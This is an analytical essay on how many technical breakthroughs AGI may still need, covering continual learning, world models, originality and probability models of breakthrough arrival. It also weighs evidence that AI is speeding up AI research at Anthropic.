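In *At the threshold*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre lists 15 capabilities in which AI fell short of human experts. For each, he estimates the percentage chance that scaling, known techniques or new techniques will bring AI to human level and beyond.

| Capability | Scaling | Known techniques | New techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
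| Reasoning | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Planning | 10 | 85 | 5 |
| Truth-grounding (not inventing facts) | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| Flexible problem-solving | 15 | 75 | 10 |
| Learning and memory | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| Abstraction and recursion | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| World models | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Agency | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Self-direction | 40 | 45 | 15 |
| Self-reference | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Self-awareness | 20 | 55 | 25 |
| Embodied intelligence | 5 | 85 | 10 |
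| Multi-sense processing | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Originality | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Sentience | 5 | 10 | 85 |

He based the list mainly on systems from mid-2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After reasoning models appeared, he updated his predictions but rewrote only the reasoning row, because he considered that capability essentially solved. That row's figures add up to 105, presumably because he raised one and forgot to lower another.

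Aguirre concludes that we are "quite on-track" for broadly above-human intelligence through scaling and known techniques. The table seems to support this for capabilities taken individually, since no capability except sentience has a new technique as its most likely route. But a system with all of these capabilities requires success on every one, and many small risks of failure can add up to a large one.

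We can leave out sentience, the capacity to have experiences, because Aguirre doesn't think autonomous general AI clearly requires it. If the other 14 risks are independent, the chance that no capability needs a new technique is

0.95⁴ × 0.9⁴ × 0.85³ × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7 ≈ 0.138

or about 14 percent. On average, 1.8 of the 14 capabilities would need one.

Aguirre points out that progress in one capability usually comes with progress in others. Such links could raise the 14 percent chance that no capability needs a new technique, but not above 70 percent, because world models alone have a 30 percent chance of needing one. The chance would reach 70 percent only if the other capabilities never needed a new technique when world models didn't. Links don't change the average of 1.8 capabilities needing a new technique, so at that limit, about six would need one in the 30 percent of cases where any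 did, although a single discovery might then supply several of them.

He also notes that AI could help advance AI without having every capability on the list. If AI research doesn't require self-direction, self-reference, self-awareness, embodied intelligence or multi-sense processing, nine capabilities remain. The chance that none of them needs a new technique is 31 percent if the risks are independent, and at most 70 percent in any case. If AI research doesn't need human-level world models either, those figures rise to 45 and 80 percent. Such a system could look for whatever methods were still missing. But Sarma and colleagues describe the possibility that systems built on current architectures can neither reach AGI nor invent the architectures that would.

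On Aguirre's numbers, at least one breakthrough is more likely than not unless the risks are strongly linked. These are one physicist's estimates, and they have no dates. They also exclude the possibility that a capability never arrives, because the three routes in each row cover every outcome.

Later progress seems to fit his estimate for flexible problem-solving. GPT-6 Astra worked out the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI probably achieved this with more scale and known techniques. But counting both reasoning and flexible problem-solving as solved raises the 14 percent only to 16, because most of the risk comes from other rows.

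### Continual learning and memory

Continual learning appears on almost every list of missing abilities. A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so it can pick up new information only through its context window, the text it can take in at one time. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said he wanted a technique that changes the model itself over time, but that nobody had found one yet. He added that DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned continually in board games, which are much simpler than the real world.

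A model could keep learning new things if its training continued while people used it. But the same weights store everything the model knows, so changing them to add new knowledge can damage what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small open model, Qwen3-4B, 20 invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the last lesson, they tested how well it remembered the first 19. The model answered 1 percent of the questions correctly when every lesson had repeated its fact in two fixed formats, and 46 percent when every lesson had used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. The original model answered 91 percent correctly when the relevant fact was in its prompt,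 although the marking was more lenient.

How well a model retained a fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught later facts. Varied examples in ten later lessons raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 points, while varied examples in the earlier lesson made no clear difference. The later lessons made forgotten facts unusable without fully erasing them. When a model taught by repetition failed every question about a fact, it typically still kept 69 percent of the likelihood gain that training had given the original statement.

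Better use of known techniques therefore helps a lot, but correctly answering fewer than half the questions about 20 simple facts would not be good enough for a human worker. The test may have been unusually hard, because most of the facts contradicted what the model already knew. But a larger model might not do better. *CLaaS* (2026), a paper on learning from deployment, cites a 2025 study by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting was worse in larger models.

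Continual learning in deployment also faces a practical obstacle. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main problem is the loss of certification, and that computing time matters less. Benchmark results, safety reviews and integration tests apply only to the weights that were tested. If a model changed every day, its operator would have to repeat the checks or trust it without them.

#### Notes and retraining

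Most developers avoid the problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now treats continual learning largely as context management. An agent writes notes on what it has learned, and software adds the relevant notes to its context when a similar task comes up.

Agents can learn well from stored notes without changing their weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights was told only whether it had passed or failed each task, and it stored short lessons for later. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of a baseline agent that could look things up but didn't learn. When the agent also saw the correct solution after each failure, its success rate reached 2.6 times the baseline, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline agent had never solved. The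 notes also worked with other models, which is an advantage over learning in the weights.

*When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that notes and long context windows will provide useful continual learning in 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough. But the post also reports that the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a stored note about apples in conversations where it was irrelevant. Khanal and colleagues found that a scratchpad never improved agents' scores on long tasks.

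Companies can also retrain their models often. The blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* describes a scenario in which Anthropic trains a new model each month on its coding agent's successful work. This might produce a very good programmer, but each update would mostly teach every customer's copy the same things, whereas a new employee learns one firm's habits within weeks.

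#### Can a model understand something new from text alone?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera who studies the brain's algorithms, thinks notes can't replace learning in the weights. He argues this with a thought experiment in the comments on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. Developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the text used to train a language model. They then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window and ask it to develop the subject further. Byrnes predicts it would fail.

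Byrnes bases this view on how the models compute. For each word fragment it produces, a model passes its context through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the layers below it. New concepts also build on one another. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. Byrnes thinks this chain of new concepts is too long to build in one pass, and the next pass has to start again from the beginning. A student's brain changes as she reads the same book, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week makes sense in the fourth. He thinks notes don't solve the model's problem because they are just more text that it has to understand.

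A critic in the comments replies that the model's words are fed back into its bottom layer, so its reasoning can go much deeper than a single pass allows. The model could learn to write explanations that suit its early layers, try several, and notice which ones work. Reinforcement learning could reward it for doing this well. The critic accepts that current models are bad at such learning and that it might be very inefficient. He adds that automating AI research may not require learning anything as deep as linear algebra, because the models already know the field's main concepts from training.

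Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment. Astra learned the rules of new games without any change to its weights, so models can learn something new from context. But those rules build on one another far less than the concepts of linear algebra do. Learning a large company's private software probably falls between the two, and Byrnes thinks models already fail more often on unusual private code with many interlocking parts.

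Some researchers are trying to get models to learn as quickly as they do from context while storing what they learn permanently in their weights. Another commenter points to Sakana's Doc-to-LoRA, released in February 2026, which trains a second network to turn a document directly into a small set of weight changes. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. Insiders also disagree about how hard continual learning is. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever shares the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that it is a major bottleneck, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says there is some evidence that it is easier than it seems.

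### World models

A world model is an internal picture of how things work that lets a person or machine predict what will happen next, including the results of its own actions. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the lack of one is the basic flaw of language models. According to *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026), he argues that language models succeeded because "language is easy" and the physical world is not. He can't imagine building agents that don't predict the consequences of their actions.

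LeCun supports this by comparing how much data children and language models take in, as Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* reports. A language model may train on 20 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which is 60 terabytes at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 100 terabytes, at least as much data as the largest models have read.

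The comparison shows that text isn't the only rich source of data, but not that intelligence needs vision. People born blind receive none of those 100 terabytes and become as intelligent as anyone else. Some bytes are also more informative than others. Most of what a child sees each second is nearly identical to what they saw the second before, while a page of a physics textbook contains the results of centuries of observation.

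Tests of visual and physical understanding show weaknesses. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that the best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2, which asks whether the events in a video are physically possible. Other visual skills were improving quickly. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8 percent. GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 70.8 percent in the Center for AI Safety's internal tests, compared with a human average of 88.9 percent. On MindCube, a test of spatial memory, GPT-4o scored 38.8 percent and GPT-5 scored 59.7 percent.

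Some of the difficulty may come from poor visual perception. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when given the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. Khoja and Hiscott therefore expect ordinary engineering to close much of the gap, and would not be surprised if it also solved intuitive physics.

The main workaround is to train on video as well as text. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Veo, Google's video generator, is a step towards a world model, because it can't produce a convincing scene without some model of how liquids and objects behave. He admitted that its physics isn't fully accurate. LeCun's alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a more abstract description of the scene instead of every pixel, as a video generator has to, so it can leave out unpredictable details such as the exact movement of leaves in the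 wind. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to start AMI Labs, a company working on world models.

The evidence for LeCun's position is stronger for robots than for office work. In a speech in Seoul in October 2026, reported by 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that teenagers learn to drive in hours, while the industry has failed to build a car that can drive itself everywhere. He accepts that language models excel at programming and mathematics, because these involve predictable sequences. Agents already complete software tasks that would take people many hours, and they could hardly do so without predicting the effects of their commands. An accountant's work also depends much more on rules and records than on how physical objects behave. Physical world models could therefore turn out to be essential for robots but unnecessary for most cognitive work.

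### Learning from few examples

People can learn a lot from very little. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* gives the examples of driving a car after a few dozen hours of practice, learning a new job, and finding the rule in a puzzle from two examples. This ability is usually called "sample efficiency", but the post suggests that it may be a mix of different skills. If so, no single breakthrough would necessarily supply all of them.

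Language models need enormous amounts of training text. A person who takes in 30,000 words a day would reach about 220 million in 20 years. A training set of 20 trillion tokens holds about 15 trillion words, nearly 70,000 times as many.

However, a trained model can often pick up a pattern from a few examples in its context window. This is the main workaround, and Astra needed little trial and error on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that the workaround has become very powerful.

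Learning in the weights is still far less efficient. In the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, the model could use a fact it had read once in its prompt, but it needed varied lessons to store the same fact in its weights in a flexible form. Repeating the fact for more training steps, up to 192, did not consistently improve its performance on questions that required applying the fact. So this gap and continual learning may partly be the same problem. If developers found a way to turn what a model learns from a few examples in context into lasting changes, they would make substantial progress on both.

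### Originality

In *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute summarizes its interviews with experts about what stands between current systems and AI that could automate most cognitive labour. Most of the experts considered the lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming. Agents that researchers had built to write scientific papers mostly recycled old ideas or pursued uninteresting ones. Anthropic found similar faults in Mythos 5.2.

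Hassabis has proposed a very demanding test, which The Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (2026) calls the Einstein Test. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, and a system might fail for that reason alone. Passing would also mean matching the best physicist of the century. Nearly every skilled professional would fail, so an AI could be human-level, in the sense of doing cognitive work as well as a skilled person, without passing. But ordinary research does require knowing which ideas are new and worth pursuing, and this is where Mythos 5.2 has faults.

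A language model doesn't need good judgement about its own ideas if a program can score them. In DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, a language model proposes variations on a solution, a program scores them, and an evolutionary method keeps the best.

Mathematics has provided the most striking recent results. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Cybernews' *Google's AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*, Hassabis responded that mathematicians pursue such problems partly for the new mathematics they develop on the way, which can be more valuable than the answer. That is a fair point about what mathematicians value, but it also raises the standard for AI. If the claim holds up, AI will have answered a question that the best mathematicians could not, and critics will have to say what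 further kind of originality they want. Byrnes gives one answer in his exchange about continual learning, where he says language models have not yet produced useful new concepts like the matrix, which Arthur Cayley developed in the 1800s.

### Four views of how much is missing

Khoja, Hassabis, LeCun and Byrnes disagree about how far the remaining gaps are from what researchers already know how to do.

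Khoja and Hiscott expect the least novelty. They divide advances into ordinary research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning model, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the pretrained transformer. They think continual learning needs a standard breakthrough, and that ordinary work will probably close every other gap they identify. In a later note to readers, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast.

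"A Definition of AGI" defines AGI as a system with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is a lower bar than matching skilled workers in nearly all fields. It measures this with ten equally weighted abilities, on which GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. A model with no long-term memory storage could score up to 90 percent. But according to the paper, a system may also be only as strong as its weakest ability. If that is right, an average makes a model that lacks one ability entirely look much closer to AGI than it is.

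Hassabis expects somewhat more. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs", and mentioned continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He thought scaling might be enough, but leaned towards needing new ideas. By April he put the chance that the gaps required new ideas at about 50 percent, according to the newsletter The AI Corner. He expects so few breakthroughs even though his definition of AGI covers everything the human mind can do, including the greatest scientific and artistic creativity. He is sure that large models like today's will be part of the final system, but unsure whether they will be all of it.

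LeCun rejects that role for language models. In September 2026 he told students in Paris that they are "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports in French. If he is right, much of the work on language models may have to be replaced, whereas on Hassabis's view it brings AGI closer even if something else is still missing. Both men lead organisations committed to their own answer, although Hassabis's company is pursuing both scaling and new methods.

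Byrnes also expects a different paradigm, but he bases this on the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. The human cortex is a fairly uniform sheet of about 100 million repeating units, and the instructions for building a brain have to fit in a small genome. Yet the same design, unmodified, let people invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that a compact learning algorithm can do all of this, and that nobody has discovered it yet.

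One objection is that someone would have found such a powerful method by now if it existed. Byrnes admits that very profitable technologies rarely appear in sudden jumps long after they became possible, but he gives wheels on suitcases as an example of this happening. A discovery can also be difficult even if it looks simple afterwards, and Byrnes points out that mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize.

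The cortex shows that at least one physical system can learn in this way, but that doesn't rule out language models reaching the same abilities by another route. Byrnes thinks they can't. He says, for example, that they will never write a business plan, start a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He acknowledges that he doesn't argue for this claim in the post.

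He thinks the new paradigm could train a human-level system on something like a single gaming graphics card. If so, AGI might arrive while language models were still improving or long after they had stalled, and extrapolating from their benchmark scores or the industry's spending would be little help in predicting the date.

### Could anyone know that the list is complete?

A forecast that one or two breakthroughs will be enough assumes that we know roughly what is missing. The gaps Hassabis named at Davos in January 2026 included learning from few examples. The list from his April interview, as The AI Corner gives it, leaves this out and adds stable performance across all domains. These differences give some reason to doubt that we know what is missing, though they may mean little because both lists come from conversations.

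Khoja and Hiscott use a more systematic method. Their ten abilities draw on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. This is a good way to find abilities in which people differ. But psychologists could overlook an ability that nearly every adult has to the same degree but a machine might lack, because it hardly affects the differences between people's scores.

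Agreement between experts is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems, because they read one another's work and test the same models. AISI identified eight limitations, but mostly interviewed people who expect that scaling language models will be enough. It warns that unforeseen bottlenecks may emerge.

Some gaps also can't be seen until others have closed. Until a model could play ARC-AGI-3's games well, nobody could have noticed that Astra is much worse at keeping useful notes than at playing the games. Similarly, a model with excellent continual learning might learn the wrong lessons from its experience, and we would find this out only by building one.

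An unlisted gap would lower the odds in Aguirre's table. If there is a 20 percent chance, independent of the listed risks, that something he left out needs a new technique, the chance that no new technique is needed falls from 14 to 11 percent, assuming the listed risks are also independent of one another. The maximum chance falls from 70 to 56 percent. But larger models have often gained abilities that nobody had specifically worked on, so some unlisted gaps may close before anyone notices them.

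The most direct check is to give a system whole jobs. In Anthropic's Project Vend, one of the field tests that AISI describes, Claude ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit. Patel applies the same reasoning to the whole economy in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He thinks companies use AI so little outside coding because the models lack necessary abilities, and he rejects the usual explanation that new technology takes time to spread. But AISI notes that adoption often lags behind what a technology can do, so low use alone doesn't prove that abilities are missing. A failed job is clearer evidence, though it doesn't show whether better instructions, more training or a new method would have made the vending machine profitable.

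## How quickly breakthroughs might arrive

A forecaster who wants to turn "a few breakthroughs" into a date has to say how many are missing and how often they arrive. Hassabis, LeCun and Byrnes disagree about the number. We can estimate the rate from history, but the estimate depends heavily on what we count as a breakthrough.

### Counting since 2012

The usual list of breakthroughs has five entries. In 2012 a deep convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The transformer followed in 2017. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed how much language models gain from pretraining on a very large scale. In 2022 developers used human feedback to train models to follow instructions, which led to ChatGPT. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 introduced reasoning trained by reinforcement learning.

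Five breakthroughs in the 14 years to 2026 is about one every three years. This slightly overstates the rate, because the count begins in a year that had a breakthrough. Five events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If breakthroughs arrive at random, five in 14 years is statistically compatible with a true average gap of 1.2 to 8.6 years.

Other lists give very different rates. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists six landmarks on the road to today's models, starting with the first neural networks in the 1950s. Its list has two entries between 2022 and 2024 but none between 1967 and 2010, although many researchers would add backpropagation, the training algorithm that became popular in 1986. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi debates Abram, another writer on AI risk, who counts "two big pivots" in four years, chat training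 and reasoning models, or one every two years. Counting only deep convolutional networks and the transformer gives one every seven years.

The number of breakthroughs needed and the rate at which they arrive have to refer to breakthroughs of the same size, so Todd uses separate rates for fundamental advances and smaller ones.

### From first paper to wide effect

The dates above are mostly those at which a method began to matter widely. The ideas were often much older.

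| Advance | Early version | Wide effect | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1989, reading handwritten digits | 2012, image recognition | 23 years |
| Transformer | 2017, translation | 2022, ChatGPT | 5 years |
| Training from human feedback | 2017, games and simulated robots | 2022, ChatGPT | 5 years |
| Reasoning training | 2022, learning from a model's own successful reasoning | 2024, o1 | 2 years |

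The missing methods may therefore already exist in little-noticed papers, in which case part of the lag has already passed. If nobody has thought of them yet, the lag will begin only once someone does.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the next lag between inventing a method and using it at scale will be short. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the leading companies now have enough computing power to give a promising method a large trial immediately. But the post also argues that these companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale, so a good idea could sit unused for years. If scaling stops working, companies will try the available proposals within a few months, according to the post, but a quick breakthrough is plausible only if one of those proposals is good enough.

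### A model of random arrivals

The simplest model assumes that breakthroughs arrive at random, independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the average gap is g years, we should expect m = t/g breakthroughs in t years. The chance of getting at least k of them is

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

With an average gap of three years, the model gives these chances of having enough:

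| Breakthroughs needed | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 81% | 96% |
| Two | 26% | 50% | 85% |
| Three | 8% | 23% | 65% |

Even a forecaster who thinks only two breakthroughs are missing should not expect both within three years, although they would probably arrive within ten. The choice of list matters just as much, because it determines the average gap between breakthroughs. The chance of getting two within five years is 71 percent if the average gap is two years, but 16 percent if it is seven.

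These figures assume that every breakthrough helps to fill one of the gaps. A new method for generating video, for example, might be a breakthrough but do nothing for continual learning. If only half of all breakthroughs are useful for AGI, the chances within three years fall to 39 percent for one, 9 percent for two and 1 percent for three.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses a different model, Lindy's Law. This is a rule of thumb that if something has lasted T years, we should expect it to last about T more. In a common mathematical version, the chance that we have to wait at least another t years is

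T / (T + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance that an equally important advance will arrive within nine years and a 25 percent chance of one within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, there is a 25 percent chance within about five years. The post notes that people who expect language models alone to reach AGI expect it on about the same timescale.

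That is a good reply to anyone who says AGI is too distant to worry about because it needs a new paradigm. But it only weakly supports the claim that AGI is probably near, because the same formula gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next breakthrough on the scale of the transformer.

#### If we don't know how many are needed

Some people think that many more than two or three breakthroughs are still missing. Tsvi argues that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormously rich search, and that humans have found few of them so far. If ten are still missing and one arrives every three years on average, the average wait for all ten is 30 years.

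Mateusz, who attended a live version of the debate, compared the problem to whack-a-mole: Abram could suggest a fix for each shortcoming that Tsvi named, but he should still expect others that nobody had named. Abram replied that when an experiment fails, AI developers can just try again. He also thinks that they don't have to fix everything themselves, because they only need to make AI good enough at research to take over the remaining work.

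Uncertainty about how many breakthroughs are needed makes both very early and very late dates more likely. The table compares a forecaster who is sure that two are needed with one who thinks that none, one, two or five are equally likely, which also averages two.

| Chance of having enough | Exactly two needed | None, one, two or five needed |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 26% | 48% |
| Within 10 years | 85% | 76% |
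| Within 20 years | 99% | 95% |

Much of the second forecaster's optimism about the next three years comes from the possibility that no new techniques are needed. The same calculation with Aguirre's estimates of which capabilities need new techniques, again treated as independent, gives a 42 percent chance within three years and an 83 percent chance within ten.

#### Steps in order and steps of unequal difficulty

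The model also doesn't account for which breakthroughs come first. Suppose that three particular methods are missing, a separate group is looking for each, and each search takes nine years on average. With three groups searching, the first success should come after about three years, which matches the historical rate. The simple model then predicts all three after nine years.

But after the first success, only two groups are still working on unsolved problems, so the second success takes another 4.5 years on average and the third takes nine more, for a total of 16.5 years. If nobody can start on one step until the previous one is finished, the total is 27 years. These delays disappear if researchers can move to the unsolved problems and are just as productive there, but an expert on memory may not be much help with predicting video.

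Another problem is that the steps may not be equally difficult. Suppose two of them take a year each on average and the third takes seven, so the average is still three. If the two quick steps come first, extrapolating from them would underestimate the time for the last step by about six years on average. Researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, so we may learn little from a run of recent successes about how long the remaining problems will take.

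### How much AI speeds up AI research

The rate could also rise. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that the number of AI researchers has grown extraordinarily fast, and developers have far more computing power for experiments than they had in 2012. But the breakthroughs since 2012 came while both were growing quickly, so more growth of the same kind might just keep the rate steady. The best reason to expect an increase is that AI has started doing AI research.

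#### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index's scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

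Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader rated the level of AI contribution. Anthropic's own model was therefore rating the contribution of Anthropic's product. The increase from under 1 percent to 26 percent is too large for grading errors alone to explain, but the exact figures deserve little trust.

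The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the gain from the parts that do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened at Anthropic, where human reviewers became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

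#### Has research become twice as fast?

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's document was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

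METR then made its own estimate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it spent 12 August to 29 October examining internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewing staff. It concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

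The main quantitative evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that number.

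People outside Anthropic can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to verify. But in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster.

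*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by thezvi, acknowledges that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and the same rate of progress before and after it. According to the post, the unreleased internal models rule this out. METR's estimate of 1.9 times is higher than the 1.7 times in Anthropic's own report on its Haiku 5.5 model because it includes those internal models. The difference therefore reflects additional data, and we shouldn't treat it as a measurement of how much research sped up between the two reports.

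METR gives two other reasons its figure could be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, where models improve fastest, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison.

#### What employees report

Anthropic employees who used the best internal model reported a much larger effect in informal Slack polls, saying it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial by METR with early-2025 tools, software developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, even though they thought it was making them faster.

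That trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. But even if the 12-fold figure were right, the company's gain could be much smaller because of Amdahl's law, for example if much of a project consists of waiting for experiments.

Whether the acceleration is slightly below or slightly above twofold matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold there. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold if progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*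 (2026) finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic's August statement that research was not yet twice as fast is therefore weak evidence against a twofold acceleration now.

### Faster engineering and new ideas

METR's estimate concerns performance on well-specified tasks. That performance could improve twice as fast without breakthroughs arriving any more often, because engineers can improve a model a great deal with existing methods.

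Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives reasons to expect this kind of split. A researcher at Redwood, an AI safety organisation, wrote software to coordinate many agents and gave them two programming projects that would take people three to 30 years of work. With an hour or two of human guidance at the start and some reminders later, the agents produced what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on these projects. They could write tests, run them and fix whatever failed, so most of their bad decisions did little lasting harm.

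On a difficult AI research task, similar agents made only a few days to a little over a week of progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Redwood Research thinks such judgement comes mostly from pretraining, which it estimates is progressing two to three times more slowly than AI overall. These tests used models from early 2026, and later models are stronger. But according to McCandlish, METR concluded in November that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

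Tests of whole research projects show the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20 percent of the published results in the CORE-Bench benchmark in 2024 to essentially mastering it fifteen months later. But the benchmark supplies the original code and data, so somebody else has already chosen the question and the method. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on open-ended AI research questions in two case studies, and the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a general rate of failure, but breakthroughs require the kind of open-ended research that the agents failed at.

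Even so, agents without original ideas could make breakthroughs arrive sooner. Redwood Research notes that much current progress comes from fairly routine work, and that very fast engineers with mediocre judgement would speed it up a lot. If a human researcher has ten ideas and can test only two this year, agents that test the other eight make her more likely to find the one that works. They help less if she has no promising idea to test, or if each test needs an enormous training run.

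Naam's finding that time horizons on OpenAI's internal tasks have grown more slowly than METR's trend is evidence against a general acceleration. In early 2026 Redwood Research estimated that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were a half to a third of those on METR's tasks, and it didn't think the gap was growing quickly. Naam's data suggest that the gap has since widened, at least at OpenAI. Both this and METR's findings about Anthropic can be true, since success at ordinary company tasks may improve slowly while benchmark scores rise quickly. Benchmark scores are therefore a doubtful guide to how fast research is going.

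#### What a faster rate would do to the forecast

If breakthroughs sped up as much as METR's estimate for well-specified tasks, the arrival model's results would change a lot. The table starts from an average gap of three years between breakthroughs and gives the chance of having enough of them within the next three years.

| Rate of breakthroughs | One needed | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
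| Half the historical rate | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| Historical rate | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 1.3 times | 73% | 37% | 14% |
| Twice | 86% | 59% | 32% |
| Three times | 95% | 80% | 58% |

At the middle of METR's range, two breakthroughs would be more likely than not to arrive within three years, while the bottom of the range would change the forecast much less. Ideas seem to be speeding up less than engineering, so the lower rows are harder to justify than they would be if we had only METR's numbers to go on.

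The rate might also keep rising, because better AI does better research, which produces still better AI. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. It compounds only if research speeds up faster than the remaining problems get harder. If each breakthrough makes research s times faster and each problem is d times as hard as the one before, each gap between breakthroughs is d/s times as long as the last.

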